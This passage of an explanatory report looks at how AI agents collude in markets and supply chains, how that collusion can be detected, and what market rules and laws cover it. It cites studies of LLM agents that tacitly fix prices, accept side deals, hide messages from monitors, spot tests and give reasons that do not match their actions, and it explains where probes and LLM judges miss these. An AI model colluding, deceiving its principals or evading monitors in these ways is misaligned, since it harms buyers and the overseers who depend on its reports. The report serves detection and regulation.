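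The experiment is relevant to side deals because people who overlook a bad deal that their agent made honestly would probably also overlook one that it accepted in return for a favour. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on what people earned or paid, once Anthropic had adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

A company that buys the same battery pack every month is more likely to notice a bad deal than someone selling one broken bike, because it can compare prices over time and between suppliers. An agent that regularly paid 20% too much would eventually stand out. The comparison is less useful if all the suppliers' agents have raised their prices together, or if the company buys a custom part from the only factory that makes it.

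## Detecting collusion between agents

An investigator who suspects that suppliers' agents have raised their prices together must rely on the available records, which might be a list of public prices or a complete copy of an agent.

### Prices, bids and output

A screen is a statistical test that flags suspicious patterns for closer investigation. A price screen might flag cases where prices stay high after costs have fallen, or where several sellers change their prices on the same day. Screens on output and capacity flag sellers that cut production together or leave machines idle while prices are high.

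Bid screens often look for bidders who take turns winning. If three equally strong wholesalers won auctions at random, they would win 12 in strict rotation about once in 90,000 tries. But honest bidders can take turns too, because a wholesaler that has just won has a full warehouse and less reason to bid next time.

A cost increase that affects every seller can look exactly like a cartel. In the battery market, when suppliers A and B collude, each makes 65 packs and the price is $17. Output and price would be the same without collusion if more expensive materials raised the cost of a pack from $4 to $10.50. An investigator cannot distinguish the two cases using only prices and output, so they also need cost data.

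Prices that move together don't prove collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week and can all charge more on those days without colluding.

Shortage gaming, in which buyers order more than they need because they expect rationing, also triggers collusion screens. When two retailers that need 80 packs each order 150, a distributor with 100 packs can fill only a third of its orders. The distributor appears to be withholding supply, and the retailers appear to be acting together because their orders jumped at the same time. Retail sales would show that demand hadn't changed, but the distributor usually can't see them.

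In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) recommend checking whether prices stay above the competitive benchmark. They warn that this check needs data on the whole market and may not reveal which agent is responsible.

### Orders, stocks and positions

An investigator with access to a company's internal records can test for withholding by checking whether the company left capacity idle that it could have used profitably, and whether it gained elsewhere when the price rose.

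The first question is hard to answer because using idle capacity can lower a supplier's total profit, as it could for A in the battery market. The investigator therefore has to work out what level of output would have earned A the most from its goods alone, then check maintenance logs and parts deliveries to see whether A could have produced that much.

Withheld stock is harder to judge than withheld capacity. A power station can't sell the capacity it left unused yesterday, but a distributor can sell a drill next week, and may have good reason to wait if it expects a shortage. The agent's forecasts can help show why it expected one. A port strike would support an innocent explanation, but the agent's own plan to hold back deliveries would not.

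To answer the second question, the investigator has to look beyond the agent that made the decision. Suppose a distributor sells drills to independent shops at a contract price that leaves it $10 a drill, and also runs a web shop. One week, its agent leaves 200 drills in the warehouse although the shops have ordered them. The shops buy another brand instead, and the distributor loses $2,000. With the shops short of stock, its web shop sells 500 drills at $20 more than usual and gains $10,000. The missed deliveries look like a mistake unless the investigator also checks the web shop's accounts.

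One such week could be a coincidence. If the agent held back drills in most weeks when the web shop was well stocked, and hardly ever when it was empty, coincidence would be much less likely.

None of this proves collusion, because the distributor needed no partner. Collusion is more likely when a company gives up profit without gaining elsewhere. In the battery cartel, A passes up the extra $106 it could earn in a week by cheating. If A has no contract or web shop that gains from the high price, it may be holding back because it expects B to do the same.

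### The regret audit

Hartline and his co-authors built an audit around this kind of sacrifice, which they call regret. They designed it for sellers that set prices. For every price a seller has charged, the auditor asks whether a different price would have earned more in the same rounds. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from the best set of replacements:

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

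Here, T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of a unit, and xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold at price p, given what its rivals charged. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example "whenever you charged $17, charge $14 instead". A seller's regret should shrink towards zero if it is learning to compete, but will usually stay large if it keeps its price high for the sake of a cartel.

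A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass that test. In their example, two sellers both charge 0.66, but the first can recognise buyers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. No single price would earn the first seller more, because it would lose either the sales to those buyers or the margin on the others. However, it could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

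For every round, the auditor needs a record of the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the agent chose each possible price. The probabilities help the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. For example, if the agent had a 5% chance of charging $14, the auditor counts each sale at $14 twenty times. The audit doesn't require the seller's source code, its exact cost or its rivals' costs.

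In the original audit, the agent had to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed this requirement. For a price that the agent never charges, the auditor now assumes the highest regret that fits the data. Most LLM agents name one price and record no probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from the prices charged over a period, which works if the agent changes its pricing slowly. Some of Bichler and colleagues' agents did write out probabilities, so recording them needn't be difficult.

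The audit's main weakness is that sellers can behave as though their costs were higher than they are. The same reasoning applies to quantities in the battery market, where a supplier that makes 65 packs for the cartel behaves exactly like an independent one whose packs cost $10.50. An auditor who considers that cost possible will find no regret and pass the cartel, but one who knows that a pack costs between $3 and $5 will find a regret of at least $76 a week. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices failed the audit when the assumed range of costs was narrow and passed when it was much too wide.

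Sellers that don't collude can also fail the audit. Keppo and colleagues' impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged far too little and would have had a large regret, even though their low prices benefited customers. Hartline and his co-authors accept this, but argue that regulators can reasonably require sellers to pass because good pricing algorithms can do so.

The audit works better for a web shop that changes its prices every hour than for a supplier that negotiates contracts once a year, because it needs many rounds and assumes that the seller's cost stays the same throughout.

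### Running the agent again

An investigator with access to the agent can test what it would have done in other circumstances. The test requires the model version, prompt and memory the agent had at the time, and a simulated market that resembles the real one.

Suppose A's agent has been making 65 packs a week alongside B. The investigator first runs a copy of the agent against a competitive program that always chooses its most profitable output for that week. If the copy gradually moves towards 86.7 packs, it can compete, and the agent's restraint in the real market probably depended on B. If the copy stays at 65, habit or a failure to learn is a better explanation, because it is restricting output and getting nothing in return.

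The investigator then goes back to the real history and changes one action, so that B makes 97.5 packs for a week before returning to 65. A copy that ignores this change isn't enforcing anything. One that raises its output for several weeks and then returns to 65 is behaving like a cartel member. If it raises its output permanently, it may have returned to independent conduct, or it may be carrying out the permanent punishment that the theory allows. The electricity study combined a forced deviation like this with two other checks, and Tran and Yu used one to show that most of their agents did not punish deviations.

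A single replay is weak evidence because the same agent can act differently when nothing has changed, as GPT-5 mini did in the Beer Game. So the investigator should run dozens of copies with B's change and dozens without it.

A test that finds no collusion is also weaker evidence than one that finds it. Hartline and colleagues note that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a pricing program might meet, and that its designers may have hidden the ones in which it colludes. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. LLM agents may do something similar without any designer intending it, since several Claude models recognised that the vending-machine market was a simulation. Lee and Park also warn that an agent may change its reasoning once it detects a test.

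### Messages and notes

Messages can provide direct evidence of an agreement, which the other records lack. If a seller's agent writes "let's hold at 85", a cost shock becomes an unlikely explanation for the price. Agents' private notes may also show why they set a price. Reading thousands of notes by hand is impractical, so researchers often use an LLM as a judge. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gave LLM judges a pricing agent's reasoning, asked whether the agent was colluding, and used the probability of a "Yes" as the score.

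Lee and Park tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. They had nine LLMs set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues used, and compared the reasons the agents gave with the factors that statistically predicted their prices. They scored collusion from 0, for profits at the competitive benchmark, to 1, for monopoly profits. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. Sonnet's stated reasons were among the worst matches for its behaviour. GPT-5's were the best match of all nine models, so an agent can explain its prices accurately and still overcharge.

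The paper's subtitle claims that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, which is too strong. Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have spotted this from its reasoning alone. They measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not how often a reader would miss collusion. Their results do support the narrower claim that reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough.

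Messages can also make agents look more collusive than they are. *Colosseum* gave pairs of agents a private channel while they worked in a larger team on tasks such as dividing up software work, but did not tell them to collude. Across 19 models, the channel raised an LLM judge's collusion score by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. However, there was no reliable increase in the pairs' gains at the expense of the rest of the team. Some agents had evidently planned together without acting on it, or had exchanged messages that only looked suspicious.

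The researchers also checked the judge against three people who rated 36 of the transcripts. On the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, the judge agreed with the human consensus almost as well as an individual person did. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the judge's error rate, because people can also mistake ordinary cooperation for collusion.

Some deals leave no messages to read. PYMNTS notes that colluding sellers leave public prices that authorities can check, while agents bargaining privately over the last seat on a flight may leave no usable record. In a supply chain, two agents could agree on priority for a scarce part over a channel that neither company logs. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) acknowledges that detection from outside must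 sometimes fail. Messages also don't reveal sellers that hold out for high prices without discussing it, as some of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers may have done under oversight.

### How often detectors are wrong

The most useful error rates come from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), which simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 cases, some agents had secret instructions to push the worse option. Another 1,900 cases involved no collusion, but many were designed to look suspicious. In some of these, agents received the same instructions as the colluders and refused to follow them.

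Mohsin and Rahman set each detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases and had it decide before the vote. Two LLM judges that read the public discussion caught 10% and 25% of the collusion attempts, and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20%. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had argued for the worse option in public, so there was often little evidence to find.

Probes did much better. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The best one caught 86% of the attempts, but mostly by detecting that an agent had received the instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions from the agents' context, the probe barely distinguished colluders from agents that had refused. A probe trained on the choices of agents that had all received the same prompt caught 45%.

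This matters for emergent collusion, where there are no instructions to recognise. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents instructed to collude and found that the probes worked only partly on agents that colluded without being told to. In one such setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive cases. More encouragingly, Mohsin and Rahman's probes were almost perfect at detecting agents with a collusive goal trained into the model itself.

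Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose a company's agents conduct 10,000 negotiations and 1% of them are collusive. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will find 90 of the 100 collusive negotiations, but also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right.

The table compares this with a detector that raises fewer false alarms, and with the rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured. Their rates came from committees, so they are only a rough guide to negotiations.

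| Detector | Collusive cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Probe trained on agents' choices (45%, 1%) | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Better LLM judge (25%, 1%) | 25 | 99 | 20% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few colluders. Even if the first detector caught every collusive negotiation, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

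A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an investigator checks the 585 flagged negotiations with another test that has the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. The second test flags 81 of the 90 collusive negotiations and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags are right. A rise in material costs would trigger false flags on both a price screen and an output screen, so it makes more sense to follow a price screen with a check of costs, messages or the agent's behaviour in a replay.

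A flag is therefore a reason to look at more records. A company that automatically dropped every flagged supplier would mostly punish honest ones.

### Who holds the records

Different companies hold the records that these tests need.

| Record | Who usually has it | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices | Anyone | Costs and private discounts |
| Auction bids | The seller or marketplace that runs the auction | Why a bidder stayed out |
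| Orders, stocks and capacity | Each company, for its own business | The same figures at other stages |
| Contracts that gain from a price rise | The company and the other party to the contract | Usually, for the other party, the company's production plans |
| Prompts, notes and memory | The company that runs the agent, or its software vendor | The notes of other companies' agents |
| Messages between agents | The companies at either end, or a shared platform | Messages sent through other channels |
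| Internal activations | Whoever runs the model | Most of the market |

Collusion in a supply chain is hard to detect because each company sees only part of the chain. A factory sees its distributor's orders but not the shop's sales. When the shop's shelves are empty, the shop can't see that the factory's machines are idle. A marketplace sees more sellers, but only what they do on its site. Public data also have gaps. For example, they don't show which German petrol stations used pricing software.

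Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent makes a side deal with a distributor, paying too much for drills in return for some favour. The wholesaler has the strongest reason to investigate, and it can read its own agent's messages. But the best evidence is what the distributor charged other wholesalers for the same drills, and the distributor has little reason to share those prices.

The companies could pool their records, but that would also help cartel members check on each other. It would be safer to give the records to an auditor or authority that doesn't trade in the market and reports only its findings.

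Price records and invoices may survive for years, but an agent can overwrite its memory within a day, and a vendor can withdraw the model the agent runs on. Unless the company saves a copy of the memory and keeps access to the model, nobody can run the same agent again.

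## Preventing it through market rules and agent design

Buyers have usually paid the higher price by the time a detector flags collusion. Companies and marketplaces can instead try to prevent it by changing agents' instructions and permissions or the rules of the market. Researchers have tested prohibitions, fines and extra sellers in simulated markets, but the support for most other measures is still theoretical.

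### A prohibition compared with fines

The easiest measure is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a prohibition with rules that carried penalties. It used the market from Lin and colleagues' study, where two firms each make two products and tend to divide them between themselves. Six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each played 15 games under every one of three conditions, for 90 games per condition.

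In one condition, the prompt only told the agents to maximise long-run profit. In another, it also prohibited them from coordinating output, leaving products to a competitor or restricting production to raise prices. It warned that someone might be monitoring them, but nothing happened to agents that disobeyed.

The last condition added enforcement. A program monitored how much each firm produced and checked for synchronised changes, suspiciously similar quantities, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend persistent offenders. Each round, the agents saw both firms' status and how to return to good standing.

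| Condition | Average collusion level (0 to 4) | Games with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The prohibition made little difference, but the enforced rules lowered the average level in all six pairings. According to the paper, this is because a penalty deters collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain. In the battery market, each supplier earns about $94 a week more in the cartel than under competition. If a monitor catches the cartel one week in four, the penalty has to be at least $376.

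However, the comparison makes the enforced rules look more effective than they are. The collusion level measures how far firms specialise and dominate products, and the same behaviour triggered many of the fines. The notices also included instructions to diversify. An agent could therefore lower its measured collusion level by making some of each product, whether or not buyers paid less.

Buyers may not have lost much even without the rules. The two firms together would earn about 2,889 a round at the competitive benchmark, according to the formula for this market. Because the games lasted at least 25 rounds, the firms earned at most 11% above this benchmark without rules, compared with 25% for a full cartel. The result is good evidence that fines can stop agents from dividing a market, but it does little to show that fines lower prices.

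The fines didn't stop agents from offending, either. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and took action in 81 of the 90 games. The program could also punish honest firms in a different market. To clear its record, a firm needed a concentration index of no more than 0.65. Independent firms in this market would have an index of 0.54, but if each firm's more expensive product cost 60 to make instead of 50, they would have good reason to specialise more, and their index would be 0.68.

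### Why the same model obeyed one prohibition and not another

In Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, a prohibition on collusion pushed GPT-5-mini agents' prices too low, to barely above cost. But in *Institutional AI*, the same model's average collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under a prohibition.

The difference probably comes from the wording or the market, since the model can't account for it. An agent that sets prices can obey by charging less, but a firm told not to divide a market may not notice that it is doing so, because making the product it can make most cheaply looks like good business. The prohibition in *Institutional AI* also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit.

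Near-cost prices would reduce profits for the company that wrote the prompt, but they aren't inevitable. When one of Keppo and colleagues' two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices under the prohibition settled at $1.44, just below the benchmark of $1.47. These results come from only five runs per condition. A company should still include a prohibition, since it takes almost no effort to add, but should test how its own agent responds to it.

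### Changing what the agent maximises

A company can also make legal limits part of the agent's goal by judging it on profit minus the damages the company could expect to pay. Garra tested a version of this. Each round, a program estimated the chance of detection from how far prices were above the benchmark. It multiplied that chance by the firm's accumulated overcharge and subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. Nobody told the agents about the deduction, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed it.

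The table shows the results for the prompt that had led to the higher prices, including a test in which Garra added a third seller.

| Condition | Average price | Competitive benchmark | Games above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller added | $1.33 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

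A small deduction was enough, averaging less than 5% of profit in the last 50 rounds. But Garra could calculate it because he knew the demand formula and therefore the benchmark. A real company would have to estimate both, and an estimate that was too high would let its agent overcharge. The test also used one model and only seven games per condition.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising agents' prompts led to more stable tacit collusion, which carried over to markets the agents hadn't seen. If an agent's goal leaves out damages, a company that tries many prompts and keeps the most profitable one might unintentionally select a collusive prompt. To avoid this, the company would have to count expected damages when choosing the prompt as well as when judging the agent.

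The deduction suits cases where sellers jointly raise prices or restrict output. It would be less effective against side deals that harm the agent's own principal, because the agent could leave the favours it receives out of the accounts.

### Training sellers to keep prices stable

Training could in principle build similar limits into the model itself, but training for the wrong goal could make matters worse. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained sellers to avoid price wars, which are nearly the opposite problem from collusion. In their main test, five firms sold the same good for a simulated year, and each unit cost them $1. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, mostly after cutting prices below cost to undercut one another. The survivors then charged about 3.4 times the unit cost. Firms running on Claude Sonnet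 4.6 all survived and charged about 1.9 times the unit cost.

The first attempt was a prompt that told firms to stay above cost and, when competitors cut their prices, "DO NOT FOLLOW THEM DOWN". It helped when each customer saw only one price. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms still failed, even if all of them had the prompt. Training a small model on simulated markets worked better. Untrained firms that competed with trained ones went from never surviving to surviving 68% of the time. Prices settled near $2, although firms also had to pay overheads and a tax.

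These measures prevent bankruptcies, but they could also help sellers keep prices high. If all five firms hold their prices regardless of what the others do, the market has a price floor without any agreement. The study's overall score wouldn't reveal this because it averages stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit, with no separate term for how much buyers pay. A durable cartel could score well. Anyone who trains selling agents this way should include buyers' costs in the training goal.

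### What an agent may sign

Suppose a distributor's agent offers a retailer on-time deliveries if it keeps its shelf price above $80. The retailer could block this deal by letting its purchasing agent agree only to a price, quantity, quality and delivery date for its own orders. Ordinary software would reject any other term before it became binding, even if the agent favored it. This restriction would target deals in which one company controls a rival's supply and written promises to stay out of a region.

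Some excluded terms are useful. A factory may reasonably want an exclusive distributor, and a hospital may need priority in a shortage. The agent could pass such terms to a person, along with the alternatives it had rejected and any benefit to the other side. If an agent conducts 2,000 negotiations and 2% involve exclusivity or allocation, someone has to review 40. If the share were much higher, review would probably become a formality. The employees in Anthropic's office market judged deals by weaker agents to be as fair as those by stronger ones, so people may also approve bad terms because they look fair.

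Neither measure would stop sellers that merely watch each other's prices, and agents could still exchange favours that they never write into a contract.

Making agents' promises more binding is a separate issue. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested eight conditions in a market where 18 agents bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent made one good and needed the other two. They gradually added traders that always took the goods they were offered without delivering their own.

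| Condition | Honest agents' average total gain |
|---|---|
| A neutral program completes trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can change trading partners | 1,352 |
| Escalating fines, adapted from *Institutional AI* | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The neutral program did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed it a trade. Contracts did worse than communication alone, partly because agents with contracts made fewer than a quarter as many trades. Each result comes from a single game with one model, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

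The study is about cheating on trades, not collusion, and its best measure, a program that guarantees deals, could help a cartel. Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena kept failing because nobody would enforce them, and a program that guaranteed any deal would give rival sellers that enforcement. The program should therefore guarantee only the exchange of goods and money, not promises about other customers, resale prices or total output.

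### Sharing out scarce goods

Allocation rules matter most when agents collude by hoarding goods and then auctioning what is left. They can also reduce shortage gaming.

Suppose a distributor has 100 drills, two wholesalers each need 60, and the distributor rations the drills in proportion to orders. If both wholesalers order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 120 while the other orders 60, the first gets 67 and the second gets 33. The first then has seven more drills than it needs, which it can resell to its rival.

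Allocation by past sales removes the gain from exaggerating orders. If both wholesalers bought the same amount last year, each is entitled to 50 drills no matter how many it orders. But if the first bought 80% of last year's drills, it is entitled to 80. The second gets 40 if the first takes only the 60 it needs, but if the first takes all 80, the second gets 20 and may have to buy the rest from its rival at a markup. A new wholesaler has no claim to any drills because it bought none last year.

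The distributor could reserve some drills for newcomers and limit each buyer to what it can show it needs. It should also base the shares on purchases made before anyone expected a shortage, or agents will buy extra drills in ordinary times to get a larger share later. Even then, fixed shares could help wholesalers that have divided the market, because none of them can use the shortage to take another's customers.

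Equal shares wouldn't favour incumbents, but a small shop could claim as much as a large chain. A buyer might also pose as several companies to collect several shares, so the distributor would need to check who owns each buyer. In a second market in *Agent Bazaar*, one agent sold poor cars under several false identities, though that experiment concerns fraud by a seller rather than buyers claiming extra shares.

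Charging for cancelled orders discourages buyers from reserving goods they don't need, but raising the fee above the cost of storing those goods has no further effect. In the earlier example, two retailers needed 80 battery packs each but ordered 150, because a leftover pack cost only $1 to store. If they could cancel for free, their orders would have no upper limit. A cancellation fee of 50 cents would limit each order to 300, and a fee of $1 would limit it to 150. With a higher fee, orders would stay at 150 because the retailers would store the surplus packs instead of cancelling them. They would order only the 80 packs they need if each surplus pack cost them about $1.88.

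Cancellation fees should therefore work better for goods that are expensive to store, or for reserved lorry space, than for drills. They also penalise honest buyers whose own customers back out, and may lead buyers to order too late.

### Making shortages less profitable

A position limit caps how much a company can gain from contracts that pay out when the price rises. Supplier A cut its output from 80 packs to 55 because it held a contract that paid $50 for every dollar the price rose. Under a limit of $10 per dollar, its most profitable output would be 75 packs. The limit has to cover the whole company, since one agent may plan production while another trades the contracts.

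Such limits address shortages that agents cause to profit from them, but not ordinary withholding, since A would make only 80 packs even without a contract. They can also prevent buyers from insuring themselves against high prices. It would be better to apply the strictest limits to companies that control supply and to exempt contracts that reward a lower price.

Requiring producers to offer their available capacity addresses joint restrictions on output more directly. The rule also has to limit the asking price, or producers could comply by asking a price that nobody would pay. Someone then has to estimate costs and check whether machines reported as broken really are. Checking is hard because producers can invent outages, as when Enron asked a power plant to make up a reason to shut down.

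The duty could also discourage investment. If A and B each had to sell all 100 battery packs they could make, the price would be $10, below the competitive benchmark of $12.67. Each would earn $600 a week instead of $751 and might build a smaller factory next time.

A marketplace could use a milder rule against short, deliberate shortages, requiring a seller that removes drills from sale to keep them off the market for a day. The seller would lose a full day of sales, far longer than the two minutes that the airport drivers gave up. The rule would need an exception for sellers that remove stock because of a safety fault or a listing error.

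### New and spare suppliers

When a third seller that chose prices at random around $1.47 joined the market in Garra's experiment, the two LLM agents cut their prices by about 40 cents. Adding a seller lowers the competitive benchmark by only nine cents. The rest of the drop suggests that the newcomer also disrupted whatever had kept prices high, although the agents ended up charging slightly less than was in their own interest.

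Adding another LLM agent may not have the same effect, since sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study charged more when there were three of them than when there were two. A seller that ignores the others' signals probably disrupts collusion more than one that learns to follow them, which is also an argument for some diversity of models.

A spare supplier is most useful when one company controls its rivals' supply. A retailer that can get its battery packs elsewhere has less reason to accept a condition on its shelf prices. Ng and Shen's agents also did fairly well when they could drop bad partners and find new ones. But a spare supplier costs money even when nobody needs it. The retailer has to test the spare supplier's products and order enough to keep it in business, and may lose bulk discounts from its main supplier.

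### What rivals may see and say

Restricting what competitors know makes a cartel harder to run, as Keppo and colleagues found when they hid past prices from one of two sellers. A marketplace could let buyers compare current prices without automatically sending sellers everyone's price history. It could also restrict messages between rival sellers while leaving buyers and suppliers free to discuss deliveries. That would slow explicit agreements, but sellers could still signal through any prices they can see.

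In auctions, sealing bids and announcing the winner late make it harder for a bidding ring to check on its members. Losing bidders then can't easily tell whether the seller followed its own rules, so an independent auditor may have to verify this.

Restrictions on information can also shift money from one company to another. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) give a made-up example of two companies choosing agents to bargain over a contract. Banning a tool that looks up market prices raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. All of the gain goes to the company that never had the tool, and the other company loses slightly.

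The greatest harm to a supply chain may be a worse bullwhip effect. In the earlier example, the factory tried to make 260 battery packs when customers wanted 110. If every company had known how many packs customers were buying and based its reserve on that number, the factory would have tried to make only 150.

Publishing total sales isn't a safe compromise when there are only two suppliers. If supplier A makes 65 packs and the published total is 162.5, A knows at once that supplier B made 97.5 and broke their agreement. Publishing the total after a long delay would hide this for a while, but old figures are little use for planning next week's production.

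It would be safer for shops to send each factory only the sales of its own products. The factory could then tell a real rise in demand from a distributor filling its warehouse, without receiving rivals' prices, stock levels or production plans. A sudden drop in sales might still make the factory suspect that a rival had cut its price, but it would probably notice the drop from its orders anyway.

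## What the law covers

Companies that let their agents collude risk fines and lawsuits, but a high price isn't illegal in itself. In both the United States and the European Union, whether a high price is legal depends mostly on how the agents brought it about.

| What the agents do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Email each other a price floor or an output cut | Illegal | Illegal |
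| Reach the same result by watching each other | Usually legal | Usually legal |
| Supply a shop in return for its promise to keep its shelf price up | Depends on the effects | Almost always illegal |
| Hold back stock while owning a contract that gains from the price rise | Illegal in some markets, with proof of intent or recklessness | Illegal in some markets, usually without proof of intent |

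### An emailed price floor

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree on prices or output, American courts don't ask whether the price was reasonable. If the agents of battery suppliers A and B agreed by email to make 65 packs a week each, the agreement would be illegal even if both suppliers went on making 86.7. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has much the same effect, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

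American buyers can also sue for three times their losses. In the battery market, the cartel raises the price by $4.33 on 130 packs, so buyers lose $563 a week and could claim $1,690. The two suppliers together gain only $188 a week, so the cartel loses money if buyers win more than about one time in nine. European buyers can recover only what they lost, which raises that threshold to about one in three, although a fine could make up for the smaller damages.

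### The same price without a message

If the two agents settle on 65 packs by watching each other, buyers lose the same $563 but probably have no case. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful", and in 2007 it held that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to start a lawsuit. Buyers also need evidence of an agreement, which lawyers call "plus factors", such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. But agents can give up the extra profit from cheating just to avoid retaliation, without any agreement, so this evidence can't always separate an agreement from tacit collusion.

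Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without an agreement. The rule is broader than the American one, but it still requires direct or indirect contact. The EU's Court of Justice allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In 1993, it held that matching prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

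Even slight contact can be enough for a court to find collusion. In the Eturas case, a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies took part if they knew about the message and did not distance themselves from it. An agent that receives the message "let's all hold at 85" and doesn't object could put its company in a similar position. It is unclear whether the law would treat a company as knowing about a message that only its agent has read.

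In the United States, an invitation to collude that nobody accepts isn't an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over such invitations under a separate law against unfair competition. A company could therefore face a case over its agent's proposal even if every rival's agent rejected it.

### Supply in return for a shelf price

American and European law differ most on resale price maintenance. Suppose a distributor's agent delivers drills to a shop only after the shop promises to charge at least $80. Until 2007, such a deal was automatically illegal under American federal law. The Supreme Court then ruled in the Leegin case that courts must weigh the harm against possible benefits, such as protecting shops that give customers advice. Some states, including Maryland, have stricter rules.

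An American supplier may also announce a minimum price and stop supplying shops that charge less, because this doesn't involve an agreement. The rule protects only suppliers that don't negotiate, so an AI agent whose job is to negotiate could easily lose that protection. If it warns a shop, gets a promise of higher prices and then resumes deliveries, it has probably made an agreement.

The EU classes minimum resale prices as a "hardcore" restriction, so a supplier that imposes them loses an exemption that covers most ordinary supply contracts. The supplier can still argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, but this rarely works. The rule also covers discounts that depend on the shelf price, so a deal like the one Claude Opus 5 offered its competitors in Vending-Bench Arena would probably be illegal in the EU. Suppliers may recommend a price as long as they don't enforce it with pressure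 or rewards.

### Withholding with something to gain

Supplier A cut its output from 80 packs to 55 because it held a contract that paid more when the price rose. It did this alone, so the rules on agreements don't apply, but laws against market manipulation might.

The American Commodity Exchange Act bans manipulating the price of a commodity. In a traditional case, the regulator has to prove that the trader had the power to move the price, and intentionally caused an artificial price. A newer rule covers deception by traders who were only reckless. After the California electricity crisis, Congress gave the federal energy regulator a similar power over wholesale gas and electricity. A power producer that fakes a breakdown while its traders bet on higher prices could violate these rules.

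One EU regulation covers manipulation in wholesale energy markets, and another covers it in financial markets, including contracts on commodity prices. Both define manipulation largely by its effect, such as keeping a price at an artificial level, so regulators usually don't have to prove intent. A company accused of manipulation can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

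This difference matters if A's agent learned by trial and error that low output makes the contract pay, because there may have been no intent to manipulate anything. An American regulator would probably have to show that the people who built or supervised the agent were at least reckless, while a European regulator could focus on the price.

Most goods in a supply chain fall outside these rules. Cordless drills have no futures market, so a distributor that undersupplies shops and profits through its own web shop probably isn't manipulating a market in the legal sense. A dominant company might still violate Article 102 of the EU treaty, which can cover limiting production at consumers' expense. American law is more tolerant of a monopolist that only charges high prices.

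### Who answers for an agent

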